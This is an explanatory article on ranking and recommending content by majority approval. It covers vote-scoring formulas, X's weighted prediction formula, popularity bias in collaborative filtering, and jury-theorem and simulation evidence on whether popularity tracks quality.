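# Majority approval as an objective for ranking and recommending content

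## What is ranking by majority approval?

Ranking by majority approval means ordering posts, videos, comments, products or answers by how many people have approved of them or how likely people are to approve of them. It determines the order of comments in many Reddit discussions and contributes to the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter). Despite the name, a system that ranks this way need not check whether a majority approves of any item, and an item can rank first even if most of the people who saw it gave no sign of liking it.

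The raw material is the approval signal: an action that a platform reads as endorsement, such as an upvote, a like or a thumbs-up.

### From a pool of items to an ordered list

The software that orders the items is usually a recommender system. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines this as an algorithm that selects which items from a large pool a user should see. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual steps. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough procedure narrows the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then scores each candidate, and the highest scorers go to the top. Many systems finally adjust the list as a whole, for instance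 to vary the topics.

Even 100 items can be ordered in more than 10<sup>156</sup> ways, according to testimony from MIT (2021), so a ranking system cannot try every possible list. Instead, designers generally have it score each item separately and sort by score. The score reflects the system's objective, which is the quantity its designers built it to maximise. When the objective is approval alone, the comment with the most upvotes comes first.

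Large platforms rarely rank by approval alone. The documentation that X (2026) published with the code of its "For You" feed lists fifteen actions that a user might take on seeing a post. They include liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering and following the author, as well as blocking, muting or reporting the author or the post. A model estimates the probability of each action for each user and post. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for the hostile actions, and adds up the results (the next section covers such formulas). It is hard for outsiders to tell how much a like counts, because X's release did not appear to include the weights, as the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* pointed out.

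The word "objective" also has a wider use, which often causes mistakes in arguments about platforms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels at which a company can be said to maximise something. From highest to lowest, they are: company-wide goals such as revenue or the number of daily users; the goals a team pursues over six to twelve months; the results of one- or two-week experiments that inform whether a new feature launches; and the terms inside the ranking function. A company can put predicted likes into its ranking function while its managers care only about revenue, in which case approval is the objective of the ranking but a means to revenue for the company.

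### Four things called "popular"

Suppose that 10,000 people see a joke about airport queues and 300 of them like it. On the same day, 400 people, most of them cyclists, see a guide to straightening a bent bicycle wheel, and 240 of them like it. Which post is more popular depends on what "popular" means. The figures below and the user in the last row are invented.

| Measure | Airport joke | Wheel guide |
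|---|---|---|
| Approval count | 300 | 240 |
| Share of viewers who approve | 3% | 60% |
| Approval by a majority of viewers | No | Yes |
| Predicted chance that one particular user, who does not cycle, will approve | 4% | 1% |

Ranking by approval count puts the joke first, even though only 3% of its viewers approved of it. Each additional viewer is another chance for a like, so the count partly measures how widely the platform has already shown a post.

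Dividing by the number of viewers removes that advantage, but the resulting share depends on who saw the item as well as on the item itself. The guide's 60% comes from an audience of cyclists. If the platform showed the guide to 10,000 people picked at random, its share might well drop below the joke's.

Majority approval means approval by more than half of a group, and the group has to be stated because the percentage depends on it. If 100 people had also voted the joke down, 75% of its voters would approve of it, as would 3% of its viewers and, on a site with a million members, 0.03% of the membership. A site that prints "75% upvoted" under a post has chosen the group that makes approval look highest.

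We don't know what the 9,700 silent viewers thought of the joke. Some disliked it, some scrolled past without reading it, and some laughed but didn't bother to tap. The 3% figure counts only those who acted, so it is a poor estimate of how many were pleased, and it doesn't show that the majority disapproved. Rates this low are common. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* puts the chance that a user engages in any way with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and at a little over 5% on TikTok. A ranking system that required likes from a majority of viewers would have almost nothing to recommend.

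Most large feeds now use the figure in the last row of the table. *Context-Based Tweet Engagement Prediction* (2023) contrasts the simplest recommenders, which give everyone the same ranking, with the personalised ones now common in shops and social media. MIT reports that engineers at several firms call the personal estimate "p-like", meaning the probability that this user will like this item. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, most systems estimate it from how similar users engaged with similar posts. *Recommended Selves* (2026) compares the method to an actuary's, because it assigns a person to a class and predicts from the class's record.

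Personal prediction also relies on the judgment of a crowd. A p-like of 4% is roughly the approval rate among people who resemble the user. Personalisation replaces one large crowd with many smaller ones, and in each of them, what others liked still largely determines what a newcomer sees.

### Approval, engagement and quality

Engagement is the broader category, covering any measured reaction to an item, whether or not it expresses approval. Cunningham and colleagues count clicks, comments, viewing time and even downvotes. A furious reply is therefore engagement, as is a long look at a photograph of a car crash. Some reactions are hard to interpret. After Facebook added an "angry" reaction to the Like button in 2016, a user who pressed it under a report of cruelty to animals might have been condemning the cruelty, the reporter or the post.

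Engagement and approval can differ in practice. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it nears the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they do not like it. Evidence about feeds that maximise engagement is therefore only partly relevant to approval, and vice versa.

A ranking uses approval or engagement as a proxy for its ultimate goal. Stray and colleagues observe that most metrics in these systems are proxies, standing in for something the designers care about but cannot measure directly. That goal is usually called quality, a term with at least three senses.

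Independent appeal is how much people would like an item if they saw it without a vote count or a favoured place on the page. For a song or a joke, this may be all anyone wants to know. Appeal differs from accuracy, since a charming video about a false cure for insomnia can be very appealing. Votes are evidence of accuracy only to the extent that voters can judge it. Value on reflection is what a user would endorse having seen after thinking about it. Someone may enjoy spending an hour on a celebrity quarrel at midnight but see no appeal in it the next morning. A correct explanation of a tax form may be dull and still be the most useful thing they read all week.

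Platforms measure some of this separately. Facebook has surveyed users about whether a post was worth their time, which comes closer to measuring value on reflection than a like does. YouTube uses predicted labels for "authoritative" content, which are aimed more at accuracy. A like can combine several kinds of approval. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammy awards may approve of the awards, the artist or the dress.

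### A short history

Ranking by other people's approval is older than social networks. In the early 1990s researchers, some of them at the University of Minnesota's GroupLens laboratory, developed collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. Amazon brought the technique to a mass audience in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Digg, launched in 2004, let users submit links and vote them up or down, and Reddit appeared a year later, as PC Gamer's *Digg, which just relaunched in January, lays off staff and shuts down* (2026) recounts. The Like button has no single inventor. Liedtke (2025), in *The Like button almost didn’t make it onto Facebook*, traces it through a thumbs-up sketch by a Yelp employee in May 2005 and a button on the small network FriendFeed in October 2007 to Facebook's version, which arrived on 9 February 2009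 after Zuckerberg had resisted it for nearly two years. In 2010 Facebook still ranked its feed with a formula whose weights engineers set by hand, but machine learning soon replaced it. Instagram and Twitter switched to feeds ordered by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit did so in 2021. Votes, which on Digg were a public tally that anyone could check against the order of the page, are mostly training data for a model in a modern feed.

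### Why designers choose approval

The first attraction is that approving a post takes the reader almost no effort and gives the platform a record that a computer can add up. Before the Like button, Facebook users could acknowledge a friend's post only by commenting on it, and popular posts gathered long strings of comments, many of them one or two words long, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The inside story of how Facebook designed the like button*. The button replaced those comments with a tap. Zuckerberg had feared that people would comment and repost less if they could respond so easily, but the New Statesman (2015) describes this fear as unfounded.

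Approval signals are also immediate and plentiful. A company may want loyal customers or a well-informed public, but no one can trace either outcome back to the choice of one post for one user. Reactions give feedback on every post in the feed, as the Knight First Amendment Institute stresses, and even a user who does nothing supplies a data point. By contrast, surveys reach a very small fraction of users, and Stray and colleagues note that paid annotation is costly and therefore scarce. Companies train models to predict the missing survey answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues used item-level surveys in some form, but one of them reported that its predictions typically correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2.

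One argument for ranking by votes is that users understand them. Facebook's launch announcement presented the Like button as much like a rating, and people knew the thumbs-up long before they had accounts. Finer scales turned out to be less useful than they looked. YouTube replaced its five-star ratings with like and dislike buttons in 2010, after its designers found that viewers rarely gave two, three or four stars. The argument is stronger for voting sites than for feeds, because anyone can follow a rule that puts the most upvoted posts on top, but knowing what a thumbs-up means does not help a user work out why a model that makes fifteen predictions chose a particular post.

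Ranking by majority approval also spares a platform's operator from having to judge content. *An Educational Tool for Learning about Social Media Tracking, Profiling, and Recommendation* (2024), which describes software that teaches children how feeds work, notes that a recommender can recommend images without understanding them, provided that it has engagement data from many users. The same method works for recipes, sermons and football in any language. An operator that ranked posts by its own opinion would need an enormous editorial staff and would have to defend every choice to people who disagreed. Letting users decide avoids both problems. Some would add that it is fairer, but that is a moral claim that needs its own defence.

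Commercial results also support this, although they concern engagement as a whole. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a largely chronological feed. Over the next three months, those users spent on average 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Predicted reactions can't be credited with the whole difference, because the comparison was with the full production ranking, which contains many other terms. Time spent also isn't a measure of satisfaction. Still, a designer who proposed dropping such signals would have to justify a possible drop in time spent.

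Two of these advantages are smaller than they first appear. A signal that takes people no effort to give is also easy for bots to fake. *Digg relaunch fails after two months* (Maruccia, 2026) reports that after Digg relaunched in January 2026, its staff banned thousands of automated accounts but still could not be sure that votes came from people. The site closed in March. Neutrality is also limited, because the operator still decides which posts to remove, which actions count as approval and how much weight each one gets. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most platforms also give substantial weight to their own quality scores, so they still judge content themselves.

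## How is approval turned into a ranking score?

A site that sorts by approval needs a rule for turning reactions into one number per item. Older rules use votes already cast, while most large feeds now score each item by predicting how a particular user will react to it. To compare the voting rules, suppose a cooking site has three recipes: a pizza with 600 upvotes and 400 downvotes, a lentil soup with 90 and 10, and a plum cake, posted this morning, with 5 and 0.

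### Counting votes

The simplest rule is to score each item by its net votes, or upvotes minus downvotes. The pizza wins with 200, against 80 for the soup and 5 for the cake. But net votes, like approval counts, grow with traffic as long as upvotes outnumber downvotes. AkitaOnRails' tutorial *Ruby on Rails implementation of a (proper) Ranking/Popularity system* repeats an example from an older article, *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, in which an item with 5,500 upvotes and 4,500 downvotes has a net score of 1,000. That item would beat the pizza, although only 55% of its voters approve, compared with 60% for the pizza.

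The average rating divides upvotes by all votes. It gives the cake 100%, the soup 90% and the pizza 60%, which reverses the order. The score no longer depends on traffic, but it also doesn't account for the amount of evidence. A recipe with a single upvote and no downvotes gets a perfect score, which a recipe with a thousand voters can match only if all of them upvote it.

The Wilson lower bound, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, who published the mathematics in 1927, is a compromise between the two. It treats the people who voted as a random sample of everyone who might vote, and asks how low the approval rate in that larger group could plausibly be. Call the observed share of upvotes p and the number of votes n. If the true rate is r, the observed share will usually fall within z × √(r(1 − r)/n) of it, where z sets how cautious the rule is. Solving for the lowest r that still fits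 the observed share gives the score:

(p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

At 95% confidence, z is 1.96. For the soup, p is 0.9 and n is 100, so the numerator is 0.857, the denominator is 1.038, and the score is 0.826.

| Recipe | Votes (up/down) | Net votes | Average | Wilson bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 600/400 | 200 | 60% | 0.569 |
| Lentil soup | 90/10 | 80 | 90% | 0.826 |
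| Plum cake | 5/0 | 5 | 100% | 0.566 |

The three rules produce three different orders. The Wilson rule ranks the soup first, because a hundred votes are enough to show that most voters like it, and puts the pizza slightly above the cake.

A sixth upvote would reverse that last result. When all votes are positive, the formula reduces to n ÷ (n + z²), so the cake would rise to 0.610 and pass the pizza. A smaller z would also reverse it. The article that AkitaOnRails quotes describes the score as the value that the real approval rate has a 95% chance of exceeding. That is a one-sided bound, which uses a z of 1.645, whereas 1.96 gives a 95% interval with 2.5% left over at each end. With 1.645, the cake scores 0.649 with five upvotes and the pizza scores 0.574. Reddit's open-source code for its "best" ordering of comments used a z of about 1.28, which penalizes comments with few votes even less.

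Wilson's method corrects only for small samples. If the soup's hundred voters all came from a lentil-cooking forum, the formula would still treat them as a random sample. The formula also can't score a recipe with no votes, since n is then zero. The tutorial's code leaves such items off the list, so a site that uses it needs another way to find their first readers.

### Making room for new posts

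None of these rules accounts for an item's age. That may be fine on a recipe site, but a news page sorted by Wilson bound would keep showing last year's best story. Reddit and Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, each published a formula that weighs votes against age.

Reddit's "hot" score, in the last version of its open-source code, takes the logarithm of net votes and adds a bonus for lateness:

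sign(s) × log₁₀(max(|s|, 1)) + t/45,000

Here s is net votes and t is the time of posting, in seconds after a fixed date in December 2005. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 net vote to 10 adds as much to the score as going from 10 to 100. The 45,000 seconds are twelve and a half hours, so a post needs ten times the net votes to match one submitted twelve and a half hours later. The cake, with 5 net votes, would score the same as the pizza, with 200, if the cake's author had posted it 20 hours later. Since t never changes after posting, two posts keep their order until someone votes on one of them.

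Hacker News divides by age instead. Stories there have no downvote button, so the formula works from the approval count alone:

(points − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8

Subtracting 1 removes the submitter's own vote. The published code then applies penalties, for instance to posts without a link. A ten-hour-old story with 101 points scores 0.45 and ranks below a two-hour-old story with 11 points, which scores 0.52. If nobody votes on either for the next ten hours, the older story's score falls to 0.15 and the newer one's to 0.05, so the older story moves back ahead. A new story therefore soon loses its early lead if it collects no more votes.

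### Adding up predicted reactions

Under all of these rules an item has one score, the same for every visitor. A feed that ranks by predicted reactions computes a separate score for each pair of viewer and post. In symbols, the weighted sum that X uses is:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability that this viewer takes it)

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* described this in 2023 as the standard method on most major platforms. A company decides what counts as approval, and how much, by choosing the weights. Twitter included its weights when it released code in 2023. X's first release of 2026 appeared to lack them, but the company added them to its public code on 13 August 2026. The table shows the main values as reported in Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026).

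| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening the post | 0.4 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting | −234 |

Press accounts differ on a few of these weights. Business Today gives a follow a weight of 8 and puts a copied link at 80 times a like, but both figures look like mistakes. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, relays a Business Insider report that gives a follow a weight of 4, which is 8 times the weight of a like. A copied link has a weight of 20 and a like has a weight of 0.5, so a copied link counts 40 times as much as a like.

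For example, a viewer might have a 2% chance of liking a post about rent control and a 3% chance of replying to it. Those two terms give 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.16. If the same viewer has a 10% chance of liking a photograph of a harbour and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, the photograph gets 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. The rent post ranks higher, although the viewer is five times as likely to like the photograph. But a predicted 0.1% chance that the viewer would report the rent post would subtract 0.234 and make its total negative.

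Large weights on rare actions are partly a matter of scale. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code, explains that a common action needs little amplification, whereas a rare one needs a large weight before its tiny probability can affect the total at all. A ratio between two weights is therefore a poor guide to what the feed favours. A reply weighs ten times as much as a like, but if likes are twenty times as probable, likes contribute more. (Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, has confirmed that the feed once favoured replies and said that it no longer does, according to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*.)

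Each predicted second of viewing time adds 0.004 to the same sum, so ten seconds add as much as an 8% chance of a like, if the model's estimates go into the formula unscaled. In October 2026, X announced a model that better predicts viewing time and another meant to find posts people read to the end. The company has not disclosed how much influence either one has, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

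The weighted sum is not yet the final score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several adjustments that follow it:

- Posts with a negative total go into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post but still in order among themselves.
- Repeated posts by one author lose value: the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%.
- Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow.
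- A last step moves similar posts apart.

These can outweigh the predictions. If the rent post were its author's third in the feed, its score would drop from 0.16 to 0.07, and the harbour photograph would rank above it. When viewer and author follow each other, the reply weight on an original post rises from 5 to 20, which would raise the rent post's score from 0.16 to 0.61.

The published weights also go out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted in 2023 that platforms change their weights often, and that Twitter had already edited its file once since releasing it. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 some time after early November, by which time the weight on a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect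 the order of posts, so the penalty relative to a like shrank, from 86 likes to 79.

### Why the score is not a vote

As Antipov explains, the weights multiply the probabilities of one viewer's actions, and no term in the formula counts the likes or reports a post has received. Soon after the August release, people misread the weights and began to repeat that one report cancels 468 likes, because the report weight of 234 divided by the like weight of 0.5 is 468. X added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct them. According to the comment, a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.01 to the score and the report subtracts less than 0.005.

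The same post can rank first for one viewer and last for another at the same time, unlike in a vote, where everyone's ballots are combined into one result for all. A like still has an indirect effect, because it becomes training data and changes what the model predicts for people who behave similarly. Users can't look up how much it changes those predictions, and they don't vote on the weights.

Organised reporting therefore works less well than it would under a tally. According to Antipov, a negative reaction affects the ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed, so a group that opens a post from a link in a chat and reports it together should have little effect on its score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes, however, that coordinated reports might still influence the model's training or the separate systems that moderate posts.

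X still makes some use of vote counts. Its May 2026 documentation mentions a component that attaches engagement counts to posts before ranking. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, takes this to mean that the model may make a different prediction for a post with 500 likes than it made two hours earlier, when the post had 100. If so, popularity affects the probabilities even though the formula that combines them does not include it. Likes also affect which posts are considered for ranking. On Mick's reading, a post's 1st like and its 32nd each open another way for strangers to come across it.

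### How collaborative filtering favours popular items

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to show popular items more than users' tastes warrant. Collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's reactions from those of similar people, tends to produce this bias even without an explicit term for popularity.

Missing data is one cause. Suppose a music service finds the 50 listeners whose past likes most resemble Ana's and ranks songs by how many of them liked each one. All 50 have heard a certain chart hit, and 15 liked it. Only 12 have heard a song by a local band, and 10 liked it. The hit ranks higher, with 15 likes to 10, although 83% of those who heard the local song liked it, against 30% for the hit. The method treats the 38 people who never heard the local song as if they had heard it and not liked it. The 83% probably overstates the song's appeal, since the people who found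 it may have been looking for that kind of music. But a log of likes doesn't show who heard a song and didn't like it, so the service can't tell how large the correction should be.

More advanced versions describe each user and each item by a list of numbers and predict a high rating where the two lists match. Training adjusts the numbers to reduce the total error over all recorded reactions. A song with 100,000 reactions contributes a thousand times as many terms to that total as a song with 100. Because the model has a limited set of numbers to adjust, using them to describe who likes the hits reduces the total error most, and predictions for obscure songs are cruder as a result.

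Designers also pull estimates towards the average when an item has few ratings, for the same reason that the Wilson bound discounts a score based on five upvotes. Suppose the model adds ten imaginary average ratings to every song. A song with two ratings, both two stars above average, then gets a bonus of 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33 stars. A song with 200 ratings, all one star above average, gets 200 ÷ 210, or 0.95 stars. This is sensible as a guess about quality (here, independent appeal), because two rave reviews are weak evidence.

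The harm comes from repetition. A low estimate means few people see the song, so it collects few new ratings and the estimate stays low. Meanwhile, the hit keeps gaining listeners and data. After enough rounds, the service has plenty of data on how people react to hits and very little on the rest of its catalogue, even if some of those other songs would have done just as well with the same exposure.

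Showing some items before the data justifies it breaks the cycle but leads to a few worse recommendations. X's August code does this on a small scale. It can lift one post per feed to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if the post has had fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. Mick reports that the follower limit later rose to 50,000, and that early likes help decide which new post gets the place. If so, approval counts affect even the step meant to help posts that don't have any approvals yet.

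### What other platforms disclose

Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) called X the only major social network to have opened parts of its recommendation code, but quoted researchers who doubted that the January 2026 release was of much use for understanding the site. The August release answers some of that criticism by including the weights. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* notes that X still withholds the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules. The code comes with synthetic data instead of real users' histories, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but can't reproduce the probabilities that go into a real person's feed.

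Meta, TikTok and YouTube describe in general terms what their systems consider, such as likes, comments and viewing time, but give no numbers. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to name the main criteria behind their recommendations and give reasons for their relative importance, which a company can do in a few paragraphs. Most public knowledge of these companies' actual formulas comes from leaks that are now years old. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises the Washington Post's reporting on internal documents about Facebook's weights for different reactions. *What Makes TikTok Tick* covers a report by TikTok's engineers in Beijing that an employee passed to the New York Times. Like X's formula, the one in that report adds up predicted likes, comments and plays, and expected viewing time, each multiplied by a weight. Whether TikTok still uses it, and with what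 weights, is not public.

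## When does popularity track quality?

People who defend ranking by votes usually appeal to the wisdom of crowds, the idea that individual errors tend to cancel when many people judge. The oldest mathematical version of this idea is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group chooses between two answers, one of which is correct, by majority vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, explain that Condorcet made two simple assumptions. Voters are competent, meaning each is right more often than not, and independent, meaning one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, a majority is more reliable than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

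With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.55³, or 16.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 40.8%. The majority is therefore right 57% of the time, which is a small gain over a single voter, but larger groups do much better.

| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
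|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A larger group is more likely to be right because the expected lead grows faster than the effect of luck. Among 101 voters, about 56 should be right, but chance typically moves that number by 5, so the majority is sometimes wrong. Among 1,001 voters, about 551 should be right, and chance typically moves that number by only 16. In the right-hand column, where each voter is slightly worse than a coin toss, the same effect makes a larger group more likely to be wrong.

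A feed breaks most of these conditions. First, the question of whether a joke about airport queues is better than a photograph of a harbour may have no correct answer, unlike the question of whether a bridge is closed. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, describe the existence of an objectively correct alternative as the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. Several of the studies below supply a correct answer by defining quality as independent appeal.

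Likes are also a poor substitute for the votes in Condorcet's theorem, where everyone answers the same question. Most people who see a post don't react to it, and those who do may be unusual (a later section covers who they are). The theorem also assumes that voters are more likely to be right than wrong, which isn't always true. If a false headline fools 55% of its readers, a larger audience makes a wrong majority more likely.

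Votes are not independent when users can see how others voted, but people can also make the same mistakes without seeing each other's votes. For example, people might each be right 65% of the time on three quarters of questions, but only 25% of the time on the rest, because they have all read the same misleading stories. On average, each person is still right 55% of the time. The majority of a group of 101 such people would be right on almost all of the ordinary questions and wrong on almost all of the misleading ones, so it would be right about 75% of the time, and the majority of a million would do no better.

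Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that independence and competence are in fundamental tension, and that the supposed infallibility of huge groups rests on unjustified premises. They defend the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable. The invented crowd fits that view, since it beats its average member by 20 percentage points but never exceeds 75%.

### When counting approvals finds the best item

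Condorcet's theorem covers two options, but a web page may offer hundreds. In *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, Procaccia and Shah (2015) study voters who each approve a fixed number of items from a longer list. They ask whether the item with the most approvals is also the most likely to be the best.

In one model, the items have a true order by quality. Each voter has a scrambled version of that order and approves the items at the top of it. The further a scrambled order is from the true one, the less likely a voter is to hold it. Whether popularity tracks quality depends on how one measures that distance.

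If distance means the number of pairs that a voter has the wrong way round, the items with the most approvals are always those most likely to be the best, whatever the level of noise. Under four other distance measures, counting approvals can mislead. Suppose five people each approve two of four dishes. Two choose soup and cake, and the others choose pizza and stew, pizza and soup, and pizza and cake. Soup, cake and pizza have three approvals each, but under three of the four measures pizza is less likely to be the best than the other two. The tally misses this difference because it doesn't record which dishes people approved together. When each voter approves only one item, no items are approved together, and counting is optimal under very mild conditions.

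Counting approvals seems to lose little accuracy in practice. Procaccia and Shah used data from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers had ranked four images by number of dots or four puzzle positions by distance from the solution, and the researchers treated each worker's top two as approvals. A rule fitted to the workers' actual patterns of error picked the best option more often than counting approvals did, but by at most 4.5%.

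This is good evidence for tallying as a way to combine votes, but only when everyone has looked at the same short list. On a platform, approvals also determine what the next user sees.

### A model of popularity and quality

*How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017) modelled that feedback. The peer-reviewed version (Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018) simulated 100 million choices per run among 1,000 items, such as songs or news links. Each item has a fixed quality q between 0 and 1, which represents its independent appeal. All items start equally popular, and each choice adds one to the chosen item's popularity.

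Each choice follows one of two rules:

- With probability β, the user chooses by popularity. The chance of choosing the item at popularity rank r is r^−α divided by the sum of the same expression over all items.
- With probability 1 − β, the user chooses by quality. The chance of choosing an item is its q divided by the sum of all the qs.

The popularity weight β therefore sets how often people choose by popularity, and the exploration cost α sets how far down the list they look when they do. The table shows the popularity rule applied to 1,000 items without ties.

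| Exploration cost α | Share of popularity-based choices that go to the top item | Share that go to the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 13% | 39% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% |
| 3 | 83% | Over 99% |

The model has two measures of success. Average quality is the mean quality of the items people chose, counting each item once for every time someone chose it. Faithfulness is the rank correlation between popularity and quality, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

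When β is 0, everyone chooses by quality. Faithfulness is then 1 and average quality is two-thirds, because better items attract proportionally more choices. When β is 1, quality has no effect on choices, so faithfulness is 0 and average quality is one-half, the mean across all items.

For values of β in between, the effect of popularity depends on α. If α is 0, a popularity-based choice is just a random draw, so each one lowers average quality. With β at 0.3, average quality would be 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/2, or about 0.62. If α is 1, moderate reliance on popularity raises average quality. Nematzadeh and colleagues put the best β at about 0.4, which Ciampaglia and colleagues revised to about 0.3. If α is 3, any reliance on popularity tended to lower average quality in the published version, though the results were noisy.

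Popularity can help because people who choose by quality are not very selective in this model. The best of the 1,000 items gets only about 0.2% of their choices, twice the share of an average item. Over many choices, that small advantage moves good items up the ranking, and people who then pick from near the top benefit from others' earlier choices.

After the first few choices, songs differ in popularity mostly by luck, and too much concentration locks in those differences. Suppose β is 0.6 and α is 2, and an average song has reached first place while the best song is second. The next user has about a 36% chance of picking the average song and about a 9% chance of picking the best one. The best song's higher quality adds only about 0.04 percentage points to its chance, so the average song's lead keeps growing.

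With α at 1, a lucky leader would also tend to stay in first place, but it would attract only about 8% of choices. Most popularity-based choices would go to items outside the top ten, where neighbouring ranks get nearly equal attention and quality can still change the order. The simulations fit this explanation. With β at 0.6, average quality settled early at a mediocre level when α was 2 but kept rising when α was 1. Runs with excessive popularity bias also differed more from one another, as expected if luck decided the winners.

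Faithfulness, the overall correlation between popularity and quality, stays fairly high until β is close to 1, because quality-based choices keep most of the list in order. Nematzadeh and colleagues observe that faithfulness can be high while average quality is poor, because a few wrongly placed items at the top receive so many of the choices.

The best setting also depends on how people are assumed to choose. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) models users who each inspect K items and take the best one, with popularity affecting only which items they inspect. If those items are drawn at random, inspecting two is enough for popularity to match quality in the long run. With mild popularity bias (0 < α ≤ 1), the K needed to guarantee a match grows without limit as the catalogue grows. With stronger bias, a fairly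 small K is enough, but the top item increasingly monopolises the market.

The two results are compatible, even though an α of 1 was the best case in the earlier model and falls in the harmful range here. Gaeta and colleagues require a perfect match between the two rankings, whereas the earlier result concerns average quality. Users in their model also always check quality, which makes concentration on a few items less dangerous. Even so, if only about 0.2% of users always pick the current favourite without checking, and everyone else compares five random items out of 100, the second-best item can hold first place permanently.

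A platform can't use either model to determine what its β should be, because real people don't divide neatly into these types. But the models do show that popularity can fail to track quality even without fraud or bad taste. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) simulates an extreme case in which users react to posts at random. Under popularity ranking, the correlation between early reactions and later visibility reached 0.98 by the tenth time step, although no post was better than any other. Collaborative filtering removed this correlation, but the random reactions also contained no shared tastes for it to learn from.

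A modest remedy is to show less popular items slightly more often. In the simulations in *The role of luck in the success of social media influencers*, this gave most of the better creators a higher chance of getting an audience that matched their quality, but left the weakest ones slightly worse off.

### What happened on Reddit and Hacker News

Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, tested how well popularity tracked quality on real sites. He defined an article's quality as the score it would receive if the site showed every article to the same number of users, without vote counts or other social signals. Quality in this sense means appeal to the site's own users, and nobody can observe it directly.

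He estimated it from votes on Hacker News and five large Reddit communities, which he recorded every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. Because articles move up and down the page, he could compare votes for the same article at different positions and for different articles at the same position. In his statistical model, a Poisson regression, the expected number of votes in each interval is a product of factors for the article's quality, position, age and, in most cases, displayed score. Suppose position 5 gets four times as many views as position 30. Other things being equal, an article that gets 20 votes at position 30 is then twice as good as one that gets 40 at position 5.

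Stoddard checked the method on data from Music Lab, an experiment in which some participants saw download counts and others saw songs in random order without counts. He used only the data from participants who saw counts to predict how the songs would compare in the random-order group. The predictions were close, except that they were too low by a roughly constant factor.

Popularity reflected quality better than he had expected. The rank correlation between the two was 0.80 on Hacker News and 0.54 to 0.75 across the Reddit communities, compared with 0.57 in Music Lab. Articles of similar quality could end up with very different scores, but mediocre articles seldom became the most popular, and very good ones seldom finished near the bottom.

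These figures leave out most submissions. Only about 1,500 of the 5,000 articles posted to Hacker News during the study ever entered its main ranking, and Stoddard could not estimate the quality of articles that disappeared with hardly any votes. Luck mattered a great deal at that stage. Among articles that entered the ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission, those that happened to start on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those that started on the second.

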